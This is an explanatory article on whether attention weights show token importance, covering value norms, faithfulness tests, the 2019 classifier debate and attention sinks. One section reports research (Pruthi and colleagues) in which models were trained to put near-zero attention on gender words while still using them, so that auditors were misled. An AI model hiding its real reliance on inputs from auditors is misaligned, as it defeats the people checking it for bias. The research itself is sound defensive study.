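# Do attention weights show which tokens matter? Attention, value norms and other measures of token importance

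## What an attention weight is, and three meanings of importance

Attention is the operation by which a transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models, carries information from one word of a text to another. It gives every earlier word a number between 0 and 1, called the attention weight. People who want to know why a model gave a certain answer often shade the input by these weights and treat the darkest words as the ones that mattered. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, listed more interpretable models as a possible side benefit and pointed to attention patterns that seemed to follow the structure of the sentence. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) called the early practice of reading weights as importance "abstract and ill-defined". Whether the practice is sound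 depends on what the weight measures and what it would mean for a word to matter.

### How a transformer computes the weights

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector goes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back. At any depth, the vector is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream, and only attention moves information between positions. The feed-forward networks that make up the rest of the model work on one position at a time.

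An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. The original transformer had eight per layer. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in many experiments on this subject, has 32 layers of 32 heads, so a pair of tokens has 1,024 attention weights, one for each head.

From each token's vector a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To process token $i$, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token up to and including $i$ (it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results). It then turns these scores into weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

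$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{n \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_n/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight that token $i$'s query gives to token $j$, and $d$ is the number of entries in a key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores in a workable range. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of $q$ and $k$ were independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance $d$, so without this scaling, long vectors would make the softmax put nearly all the weight on one token and become hard to train.

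The weights for a query always sum to 1, so each one measures how well a token's key matches the query relative to the other keys. A head must therefore distribute the full weight even when no token is relevant. Much of it then goes to attention sinks, which are tokens (usually the first) that receive large weights regardless of their meaning. The formula also doesn't include the value vectors, so doubling or reversing a token's value vector would leave every weight for that query unchanged.

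When a model generates text, each new token needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it. The system keeps these in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them at every step. It doesn't need to store old queries, because each query is used only once. The cache grows with every token. *Expected Attention* (Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou, 2025) puts its size at about 320 GB for a million tokens in a model with 70 billion parameters, more than most graphics processors can hold. Ranking tokens is therefore of practical interest, because if some tokens will never matter again, the system can delete them from the cache, which is called eviction.

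### A head's output as a sum over tokens

Having computed its weights, a head adds up the value vectors in those proportions and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$, which brings it back to the size of the residual stream. Matrix multiplication is linear, so the order of the two steps makes no difference. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, used this to apply the matrix to each value first:

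$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\,\tilde{v}_j, \qquad \tilde{v}_j = v_j W_O$$

The vector $\tilde{v}_j$ is the projected value vector of token $j$, which is what the head adds to the layer's output per unit of attention weight on that token. This rewriting is exact. The layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026, *Contribution Weights*), and the layer adds that sum to the residual stream.

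A table of attention weights shows only one of the two factors in each token's term. Kobayashi and colleagues illustrate this with a token that gets a very large weight while its projected vector is close to zero. Someone reading only the weights would take this token to be the head's main input, but it adds almost nothing to the output. Elhage and colleagues make the same distinction between the matrices that determine which tokens a head moves information from and those that determine what information it moves.

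Attention weights are also hard to compare between heads. Each head's weights sum to 1 regardless of the length of the vector the head adds, so a weight of 0.7 looks the same on a heat map whether the head adds a long vector or almost nothing.

### Three things "important" can mean

A token's output share is how much of a head's output came from that token. The token's full contribution is the vector $\alpha_{ij}\tilde{v}_j$, which can be reduced to a single number in more than one way. Value-weighted attention uses the vector's length, while other measures also use its direction. The attention weight alone is a rough estimate of the output share. It would be correct if all projected value vectors had the same length and direction.

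Output share describes one head in one layer, and it describes positions more than words. By the twentieth layer, the vector at a token's position contains information from many other tokens, so weight on that position is not simply weight on the word there. Chaszczewicz notes that the input to an attention layer need not be the input to the model. In *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) say this mixing is probably why attention weights often fail as explanations.

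A second way to define a token's importance is by how much the model's prediction changes when the token is removed. Ablation measures this by removing or blanking out the token, running the model again and comparing the outputs. The result reflects every head and layer at once, and it can differ sharply from the output share. A head may add a great deal from a token, for example, and a later layer may then undo it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons clear out what earlier layers wrote by adding its negative. Ablation can, however, understate the importance of redundant tokens. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) analyses a toy model whose output gains 0.7 if either of two inputs is present. When both are present, removing one changes nothing, but removing both takes away the whole 0.7, which is most of the prediction.

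Eviction raises a different question again: will tokens that the model has not yet generated need this one? The queries that would settle the matter do not exist at the time of the decision. Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *The risk of KV cache compression*, give this future usefulness a precise form. They take a distribution $\nu$ of future queries and score a shortened cache by the error it causes on average over them:

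$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim \nu}\,\big\| \text{Att}(q \mid \text{full cache}) - \text{Att}(q \mid \text{short cache}) \big\|^2$$

Under this definition, a token is worth keeping if removing it would raise the error. Changing $\nu$ can change the ranking of the tokens even if the text and the model stay the same.

Lian, Zhai and Liu (2026) measured how much queries differ in practice. In *RefineKV*, they ran Llama-3.1-8B on twenty 1,024-token passages from Wikipedia articles and found, for each query, the smallest set of tokens that held 90% of its attention weight. That set averaged 17.6% of the cache, but the sets for all queries together covered 96.4%, so nearly every token was important to some query. Part of the spread could come from queries attending to their nearest neighbours, so they repeated the count without each query's 64 most recent tokens. A large gap between the average set and the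 combined set remained. The passages are short by current standards, and the count measures attention weights rather than effects on the model's answers. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a fixed set of important tokens.

Haverbeck and colleagues prove a related worst-case limit. When attention is sharp enough to pick out single tokens, a method without information about future queries cannot, in general, guarantee a better result than keeping tokens at random. Real eviction methods often do much better than chance, which Haverbeck and colleagues take as a sign that real caches hold a lot of redundancy. Some systems avoid having to guess which tokens will matter for future queries. *Verify Before You Fetch* (2026) distinguishes cache compression, which selects tokens before future queries are available, from sparse attention, which keeps the entire cache and selects tokens once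 the current query is known. Sparse attention therefore only has to estimate the current weights, but it saves less memory.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A ranking of tokens can look right to a human reader and still misdescribe the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. To illustrate the danger, they describe a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that seems sensible but is false.

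Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one would already understand the model. They also argue against testing faithfulness by whether explanations improve users' work. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the highlighted content words and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model must lose something. A single counterexample is therefore easy to find and proves little about how useful a method is.

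The usual tests of faithfulness rely on ablation. DeYoung and colleagues defined the two scores that most later work uses. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a classifier gives to its own predicted answer on text $x$, and let $r$ be the tokens that some measure ranks highest. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r \text{ alone})$$

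Comprehensiveness is the loss from removing the top-ranked tokens, and a good ranking makes it large. Sufficiency is the loss from keeping only those tokens. A good ranking makes it small, so despite the name, a low sufficiency score means that the top tokens suffice. DeYoung and colleagues average each score over several cut-offs (the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens) so that it doesn't depend on a single one.

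Their baseline results show that the more plausible of two explanations can be the less faithful one. On MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions, attention weights agreed more closely than LIME with the evidence that human annotators had marked. LIME perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the results. On comprehensiveness, however, attention scored 0.036, barely above the 0.029 of a random ranking, while LIME scored 0.213. The classifiers had a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, so these numbers do not apply directly to the heads of a language model.

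Cunningham and Muça Cirone adapt the procedure to large language models. They replace the probability of an answer with perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. They leave the text intact and set the projected value vectors of the chosen tokens to zero at each layer, and the effect carries through to the layers above. This is gentler than deleting the tokens, which would make the softmax redistribute their weight among the remaining tokens. A token with a zero value vector keeps its weight but adds nothing to the attention output.

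Both scores have known weaknesses. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) notes that text with tokens removed may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so a drop in confidence may reflect the unusual input more than the lost evidence. Many implementations therefore replace the token with a neutral one, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) reports. A "soft" version of the test keeps every token but blanks out a random part of each token's vector, in proportion to the token's score.

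The scores depend on the model as well as the ranking. Edin and colleagues show this with two simple models, each of which adds up four inputs to reach an output of 1. The inputs supply 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Suppose each model's inputs are ranked perfectly and removed from the top down. The first model's output falls by a total of 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second's falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Since both rankings are perfect, the second model scores higher only because it depends on fewer inputs. The gap can be wider in trained classifiers. On one dataset, the best score any ranking could reach averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can therefore be used to compare several measures on the same model and texts, but a comparison between models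 needs some correction for differences in the best possible score.

### A three-token example

To compare the measures by hand, suppose a head can attend to three tokens, A, B and C, and its projected value vectors have two entries each (in a real model they have hundreds or thousands).

| Token | Attention weight | Projected value vector | Weight × vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | (−0.3, 0) | (−0.21, 0) |
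| B | 0.2 | (2, 0) | (0.40, 0) |
| C | 0.1 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.30) |
| Sum | 1.0 | | (0.19, 0.30) |

The head's output is (0.19, 0.30). Attention ranks the tokens A, B, C.

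## The first tests: can attention weights explain a text classifier's decision?

Researchers first systematically tested the ranking of words by attention weight in 2019, using text classifiers much simpler than today's language models. Most were recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the assumption that highly weighted words are responsible for a model's output, and knew of no earlier formal evaluation of it. They found that the weights largely fail as explanations, and their paper started a dispute that lasted several years.

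These classifiers work in three steps. An encoder turns every word of the text into a vector called a hidden state. In most of the experiments the encoder is a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), a network that passes through the text once forwards and once backwards, so each hidden state can depend on every word in the text. The attention layer gives each hidden state a softmax weight and computes the weighted sum. A last layer converts the sum into a prediction:

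$$h_\alpha = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state of word $t$, $\alpha_t$ is its attention weight, $\theta$ contains the last layer's parameters, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. The hidden states serve as the value vectors. Each word has only one weight, and the prediction depends on the words only through the weighted sum, so if attention weights explain any model's decisions, they should explain this one's.

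### Correlation, shuffling and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction. Their datasets included film reviews, news articles, tweets about drug side effects and hospital discharge notes. They also tested question answering and natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

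To check agreement, they compared the attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as a word's input changes, and they computed it with the attention weights frozen. Leave-one-out ablates one word at a time. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. It is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and 0.4 means they agree on 70% of pairs.

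With a BiLSTM encoder, the mean tau between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 on newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey to 0.47 on discharge notes classified by whether the patient had diabetes. It was near 0.4 on most of the classification datasets. Attention's agreement with leave-one-out ranged from 0.05 to 0.44.

Low agreement between attention and other measures of importance doesn't by itself show that attention is wrong, because many words in a long text have no bearing on the answer and their order in any ranking is noise. Jain and Wallace conceded this. But noise should lower agreement between every pair of measures alike, and gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. Jain and Wallace left open whether attention ranks the few most important words correctly and misranks only the less important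 ones.

They then kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled the attention weights among them 100 times per text, recording the median change in the output. In one negative film review, the word "waste" had a large attention weight, yet the median change was only 0.006. Every dataset had texts in which one word had a large weight but shuffling the weights changed the output little.

Random shuffles may miss the most damaging alternatives, so Jain and Wallace also searched for weights $\tilde{\alpha}$ as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost unchanged:

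$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}} \ \text{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}),\, \hat{y}(\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon$$

JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how different two sets of weights are. It is 0 when they are identical and about 0.69 when they do not overlap. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the output probabilities. The search used an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, it found weights close to the 0.69 limit. In the film review, it moved the weight from "waste" to other words, mainly "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. Someone looking at the new heat map would conclude that the model classified the review as negative because of the word "was".

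The diabetes notes were an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a great deal, and the search found no very different weights that preserved the output. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few words that almost settle the diagnosis alone, so that moving the weights off those words removes the evidence.

### Why the encoder matters

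Another result in the same paper suggests that the encoder helped cause the weak correlation. Jain and Wallace repeated the test with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, so only the attention layer combines information across words. The mean tau with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. On the baseball and hockey posts, it rose from about 0.1 to about 0.65.

Both classifiers use the same kind of attention layer, so the difference must come from what the weights apply to. With the simple encoder, a weight on the hidden state at "waste" is a weight on that word. A BiLSTM combines information from different words before the attention layer, so the hidden state at "was" may contain most of what the classifier needs, and a large weight there would be reasonable.

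In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) avoided this difficulty by using an easier test. They checked whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states, the vectors that the attention layer adds up, by importance, and did not consider the original words. Their classifiers sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the star ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Some had one attention layer over all the words. Others were hierarchical, with attention over the words of each sentence and then over the sentences. In the hierarchical models, Serrano and Smith tested only the sentence weights.

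To delete a hidden state, they set its weight to zero and scaled up the remaining weights so that they again summed to 1. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero, giving the last layer inputs unlike those it was trained on. They first compared deleting the item with the highest weight to deleting a random one. The top item usually had the larger effect, and when it didn't, the two weights tended to be close. But even when the weights differed by 0.4, the difference in effect was often near zero. In the hierarchical recurrent models, between 84% and 90% of test documents, depending on the dataset, kept their label whichever of the two items was deleted. On Yahoo Answers, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the decision about 9% of the time.

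Redundancy accounts for some of this, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences. Serrano and Smith therefore kept deleting items from the top of a ranking until the decision changed. A good ranking should require few deletions. They compared four rankings: random order, attention weight, the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and that gradient multiplied by the weight. The gradient depends on the hidden state that the weight multiplies and on how the last layer uses that state, both of which the attention weight alone leaves out.

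Ranking by attention worked better than random order but often clearly worse than ranking by gradients. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking found a smaller decision-changing set than the attention ranking for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, it found the smaller set at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. No ranking found sets small enough to be of much use in the recurrent models with word-level attention, where changing the decision often required deleting a large part of the text.

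The encoder also affected these results. When Serrano and Smith replaced the recurrent encoder with one that mixes each word only with its two neighbours on either side, the word-level models changed their decisions after far fewer deletions. With no encoder, they needed fewer still, and attention generally did as well as the gradients or better. Two groups using different tests had now found that attention weights are a fair guide when each vector stands for one word and a poor one when the encoder has already mixed the text. A BiLSTM's mixing can't be the whole explanation, though, because Serrano and Smith scored the mixed vectors themselves and attention still ranked them badly.

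### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation result convincing but objected to the shuffled and adversarial weights. They argued that an experimenter can't replace attention weights at will, because they are computed by a component trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had bypassed that component and searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any single model would produce such weights.

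Their other objection was that a heat map gives one explanation, which need not be the only one. A classifier that chooses between two labels reduces a text to one number, and an average IMDB review in these tests has 179 tokens. Keeping the output fixed puts one linear condition on the 179 weights, and requiring them to sum to 1 adds another. The weights can therefore move in 177 independent directions without changing the output, until a weight reaches zero. With that much freedom, it would be surprising if a search found no alternative weights that gave the same output. Jain and Wallace had partly foreseen this objection. They admitted that several explanations might be valid at once, but held that a model should then highlight all of them.

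Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own. In the simplest, they checked whether a classifier needs attention by training models with the weights fixed at equal values and comparing F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall. Equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes and from 0.938 to 0.899 on the anemia notes. On AG News, a collection of news articles, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped both news datasets because, as they put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Robustness to shuffling on those datasets is weak evidence about attention in models that depend on it.

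Next they trained the same classifier from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary from the starting point alone. The weights were fairly stable on SST, a set of short film-review excerpts, but varied widely on diabetes notes from patients without the diagnosis. This makes the adversarial weights that Jain and Wallace found for those notes less remarkable.

They also trained a complete adversarial model, with parameters that had to work for all texts at once. Its training rewarded it for matching the original model's predictions and for giving different attention weights:

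$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The subscripts $a$ and $b$ mark the adversary and the original, and KL is another measure of the difference between two distributions. A larger $\lambda$ pushes the weights further apart. On IMDB the adversary reached an F1 of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, while its weights differed from the original's by an average JSD of 0.405. The other datasets gave similar results. These results support Jain and Wallace more than the title of the reply suggests. A model can make nearly the same predictions with substantially different attention, although pushing the weights further apart reduces accuracy more than the text-by-text search had implied.

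The remaining test asks whether the weights contain anything useful outside the model that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a small network, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), that processes each word without its context, and gave it fixed weights for combining the words. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
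| Learned by the MLP itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The small network did better with the original LSTM's weights than with the weights it learned itself. It did much worse with the adversary's weights, which on the two film-review datasets were worse than equal weights. Anemia was the only dataset where the adversary's weights worked as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter explain that most of the Anemia notes belong to the positive class and that a handful of words tend to indicate the label. The adversary's weights also stayed closer to the originals on Anemia than on the other datasets.

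The result makes it hard to argue that learned attention weights are arbitrary, but it is weaker evidence that they explain the LSTM's decision. The LSTM computed its weights after processing the whole text, so they could carry information about context that the small network can't obtain on its own. Weights can also highlight useful words without matching how much each word affected the LSTM. Wiegreffe and Pinter did not claim otherwise. They thought that whether attention explains a decision depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that the adversaries should concern anyone looking for a single faithful explanation.

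Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, repeated the experiment with the trained adversary and found its results hard to interpret. An adversary that must copy the original model's predictions must also copy its mistakes, which pushes it towards the same patterns in the data and probably towards similar weights. If the weights do differ greatly, the adversary may have found another good explanation or a bad one, and nobody can tell which without knowing which words are relevant.

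### Training a model to hide its attention

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) considered whether attention maps could mislead an auditor. Suppose a company must show that its hiring model ignores gender, and offers attention maps as proof. Could it train the model to put little attention on words that indicate gender while still using them to make decisions?

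They marked a set of forbidden words, such as "she" and "Mr.", and added a penalty to the ordinary training objective:

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{forbidden}} \alpha_t\Big)$$

The penalty is zero when the forbidden words get no attention and grows without limit as their share approaches 100%. One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their short biographies, which Pruthi and colleagues had sampled so that gender was a strong clue. An ordinary BiLSTM put 50.3% of its attention on gender words and reached 96.4% accuracy. With the penalty, that share fell to 0.08% and accuracy didn't change. A model trained on biographies without the gender words reached only 93.3%, so the penalised model must still have been using them. In a second task, the label depended only on the pronouns. The penalty cut the BiLSTM's attention to them from 96.8% to less than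 a millionth of a percent, and its accuracy remained perfect.

The method did not work for the BiLSTM on film reviews padded with irrelevant sentences. The model's accuracy fell by about 16 points when the penalty shifted attention away from the review.

Three graduate students then judged from highlighted biographies whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said it had in 66% of the examples with ordinary attention and in none of those with manipulated attention, though both models relied on gender. They rated the manipulated highlights almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones, at 2.67 against 3.00 on a four-point scale. The weights from Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary scored 1.00, because they were usually concentrated on a single uninformative word. The panel was very small, but its members agreed almost perfectly.

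Pruthi and colleagues also worked out how the models still used the forbidden words despite the penalty. After training the BiLSTM on the pronoun task, they set its remaining attention to the pronouns to zero. It still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, because the recurrent layers had already copied the pronouns' information into neighbouring hidden states. A model without an encoder could not do this, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. Training had instead made the vectors of the forbidden words much longer, which offset their tiny weights, as the long vector of token B does in the three-token example.

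A low attention weight on a word is therefore not evidence that the model ignored the word. An auditor who treats it as evidence is trusting whoever trained the model not to have made the weights misleading on purpose. These results don't show that ordinary training hides which words a model uses.

### Why the weights had so little effect

A short piece of algebra in Tutek and Šnajder explains much of the 2019 evidence. The last layer is linear up to the final conversion into a probability, and the weights sum to 1, so the score behind the prediction splits into one score per hidden state (with $b$ a constant that the model learns):

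$$\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t + b \;=\; \sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t + b)$$

The term in brackets is the score the classifier would give if all the attention were on word $t$. The final score is a weighted average of these scores, so attention can matter only as far as they differ. If a text has three words with individual scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, the average lies between 1.9 and 2.1 whatever the weights are, and the predicted probability lies between 0.87 and 0.89. If the scores are 4, −1 and −1 instead, the probability is 0.98 with all the weight on the first word and 0.27 with all of it on the others.

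The hidden states in ordinary BiLSTM classifiers often differ little from one another. Tutek and Šnajder found that on AG News a single hidden state, used alone, gave the predicted class an average probability of 0.887. Almost any weighting of such states produces the same confident answer. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) measured the similarity directly. On IMDB, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all of them was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for vectors with random directions. The paper also found that attention on Yelp reviews put 28.6% of its weight on punctuation, which makes up 11% of the tokens. If every hidden state summarises the text, the classifier can use the one at a full stop as well as any other.

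When all the states give nearly the same score, the model's decision does not depend on the attention weights, so no explanation based on the weights can be faithful, whether it comes from the original model or from an adversary. Shuffling the weights in such a model does not prove that weights are uninformative in a model where the scores differ.

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, thought the dispute had focused on the wrong tasks. A classifier with one input text scores its hidden states against a fixed learned vector, so attention works as a simple filter. When there are two texts, the attention weights on one depend on the other. Training with equal weights lowered accuracy by about 1 point on SST, but by 41.8 points, from 75.7, on SNLI, a natural language inference dataset. They concluded that attention weights are interpretable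 in tasks with two input texts.

The drop looks less impressive given how their main SNLI classifier works. Its final layer receives only the weighted sum of the first sentence, and the second sentence affects the calculation only through the weights. Equal weights therefore remove all information about the second sentence, and the resulting accuracy of 33.9% is about what guessing among three labels would give. The classifier clearly needs attention, but that doesn't show that the weights rank words correctly. In Jain and Wallace's correlation test, the correlations for SNLI were between 0.36 and 0.42 with a BiLSTM, about the same as for the film reviews.

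### Making attention more faithful by training

Near-identical hidden states may be the problem, so Mohankumar and colleagues added a training penalty on their similarity. On IMDB, the average cosine similarity fell from 0.69 to 0.08, and accuracy fell from 89.5% to 88.5%. The new attention weights agreed better with gradients and were mostly low on punctuation. People who compared highlighting based on the old and new weights preferred the new highlighting in 72.3% of Yelp examples and 62.2% of SNLI examples, which is evidence of plausibility but not of faithfulness.

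Tutek and Šnajder tried to keep each hidden state close to its own word. One of their methods penalises the squared distance between the hidden state and the word's input vector. Another trains the encoder to also predict masked words, so that it keeps information about the words. With the distance penalty, F1 on IMDB dropped from 88.3 to 87.1 on a 100-point scale. Shuffling the attention weights then lowered F1 by 43.3 points, compared with 13.4 without the penalty. Tutek and Šnajder consider this greater sensitivity an advantage, because it leaves fewer weightings that could account for the same decision.

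Fragility is necessary for a faithful ranking but does not guarantee one, because it shows only that the weights matter jointly. The order of the words could still be wrong. Tutek and Šnajder acknowledge that their methods are not foolproof. Retraining also yields a different model with more readable attention, so it does not help someone who needs to explain a decision the old model has already made.

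In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) later found better agreement using a different measure. They grouped the hidden states by attention rank, putting the highest-weighted state from each text in the first group, the second-highest in the next, and so on. For each group they estimated the mutual information with the model's output, which measures how much the state reveals about the prediction. They then checked whether higher-ranked groups were more informative, using a version of Kendall's tau that counts errors near the top more heavily. The score averaged 0.92 for a BiLSTM with additive attention, the type most of these classifiers used. Across all encoders, it averaged 0.80 for additive attention and 0.45 for the scaled dot-product attention of transformers.

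These figures are far above those of 2019, but they measure something else. They are averages over a dataset, so they don't show that the ranking is right for any particular text. A hidden state can also be informative about an output without having caused it. When Wen and colleagues repeated the measurement on trained adversaries, tau fell by only 0.02 to 0.09, which they interpreted as robustness. But each adversary would highlight different words from the original model while making almost the same predictions, so two conflicting heat maps can both score high on this test. Wen and colleagues note that their analysis does not trace the hidden states back to the input words.

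### The case for saliency methods

By 2020, much of the effort had gone into testing whether attention agrees with gradients. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) asked why anyone who trusts gradients as the standard would not simply use them instead of attention. They observed that the goal of most papers in the dispute was to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, and that the intended user was a model developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. Input saliency methods are designed for that purpose and follow the whole computation from the input words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one point in that computation.

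Some saliency methods multiply a gradient by the input. If $f$ is the model's score for a class and $x_i$ is the input vector of word $i$, the simplest version is

$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

The gradient alone measures sensitivity, or how much the output would respond to a change in the word. Multiplying by the input estimates how much the word that is actually there contributed. The estimate fails when the model is so confident that its gradients are close to zero. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient over $m$ steps between a neutral baseline $b$, such as a text of blanks, and the real input:

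$$s_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f\Big(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - b)\Big) \cdot (x_i - b_i)$$

Other methods either pass the output score back through the layers by fixed rules or blank out each word in turn. Bastings and Filippova argue that convenience is no reason to prefer attention. Computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the model. Blanking out words is slower because it needs a separate run for every word.

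Their argument is strong for the specific purpose to which they limit it. They don't recommend a particular saliency method, and they acknowledge that some give unreliable results. Scores for individual words also can't show how words work in combination. There is still good reason to look at an attention head's weights to learn what the head does, rather than which words decided the output.

### From classifiers to transformers

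The findings do not carry over directly to transformers. These classifiers have one attention weight per word, so a shuffle replaces the whole explanation. In a transformer, a shuffle in one head leaves all the other heads alone, and the residual stream carries each position's vector past the attention layer unchanged. A small effect from a single intervention is therefore harder to interpret. Serrano and Smith warned that a change of decision is too coarse a signal for language modelling, where the model chooses among so many possible words that almost anything might change the choice.

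There was little evidence from transformers at the time. Pruthi and colleagues tested one, BERT, with 12 layers of 12 heads. They blocked attention between the forbidden words and the rest of the text, and applied their penalty to the position that feeds the classifier. On the surgeon task, the forbidden words' average share of that position's attention fell from 13.9% to 0.01%, and accuracy stayed at 97.2%. The warning to auditors therefore applies to at least one transformer, though only in a restricted form.

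The classifier experiments suggest opposite predictions for the other claims. Tutek and Šnajder blame the similarity of hidden states on a training objective that doesn't require the encoder to retain information about individual words. Language models are trained to predict words, and adding a task of that kind to the classifiers usually made their attention matter more. Adding layers had the opposite effect. With three LSTM layers instead of one, the performance drop from shuffling the weights on IMDB shrank from 13.4 points to 1.4. They present this result as preliminary, but language models have dozens of layers, and attention mixes the tokens again in each of them.

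Even for a single mechanism, the correlation between attention weights and the measured effect of interventions can vary with the data. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) studies systems that detect faked speech. The correlation was 0.62 in one test condition and −0.28 in another, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero, although the attention maps were numerically stable in both. Some recent papers that use attention as an explanation also test it. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) adopts Wiegreffe and Pinter's view that attention offers one explanation among several, then tests its highlighted sentences by deleting them and measuring how the predictions change.

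## Attention sinks: why much of the weight falls on a few tokens

Like the recurrent classifier that attended heavily to punctuation, transformers put much of their attention on tokens with almost no meaning, often on a single one. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) measured how each of BERT's 144 heads distributed its attention over 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. The separator token, which marks the end of each text in BERT's input, occurred twice per passage, so an even spread would have given it about 1/64 of the attention. In layers 6 to 10 it received more than half.

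Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to the separator is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its function doesn't apply. Their evidence came from heads with a recognisable function. One head in layer 8, for example, links direct objects to their verbs and picks the right verb 86.8% of the time. For words that aren't nouns, the same head attends mostly to the separator. Another possible explanation, that the separator collects a summary of the passage for other heads to use, fits less well. If it were right, heads processing the separator should attend broadly to the passage, but they put more than 90% of their weight on the separators themselves.

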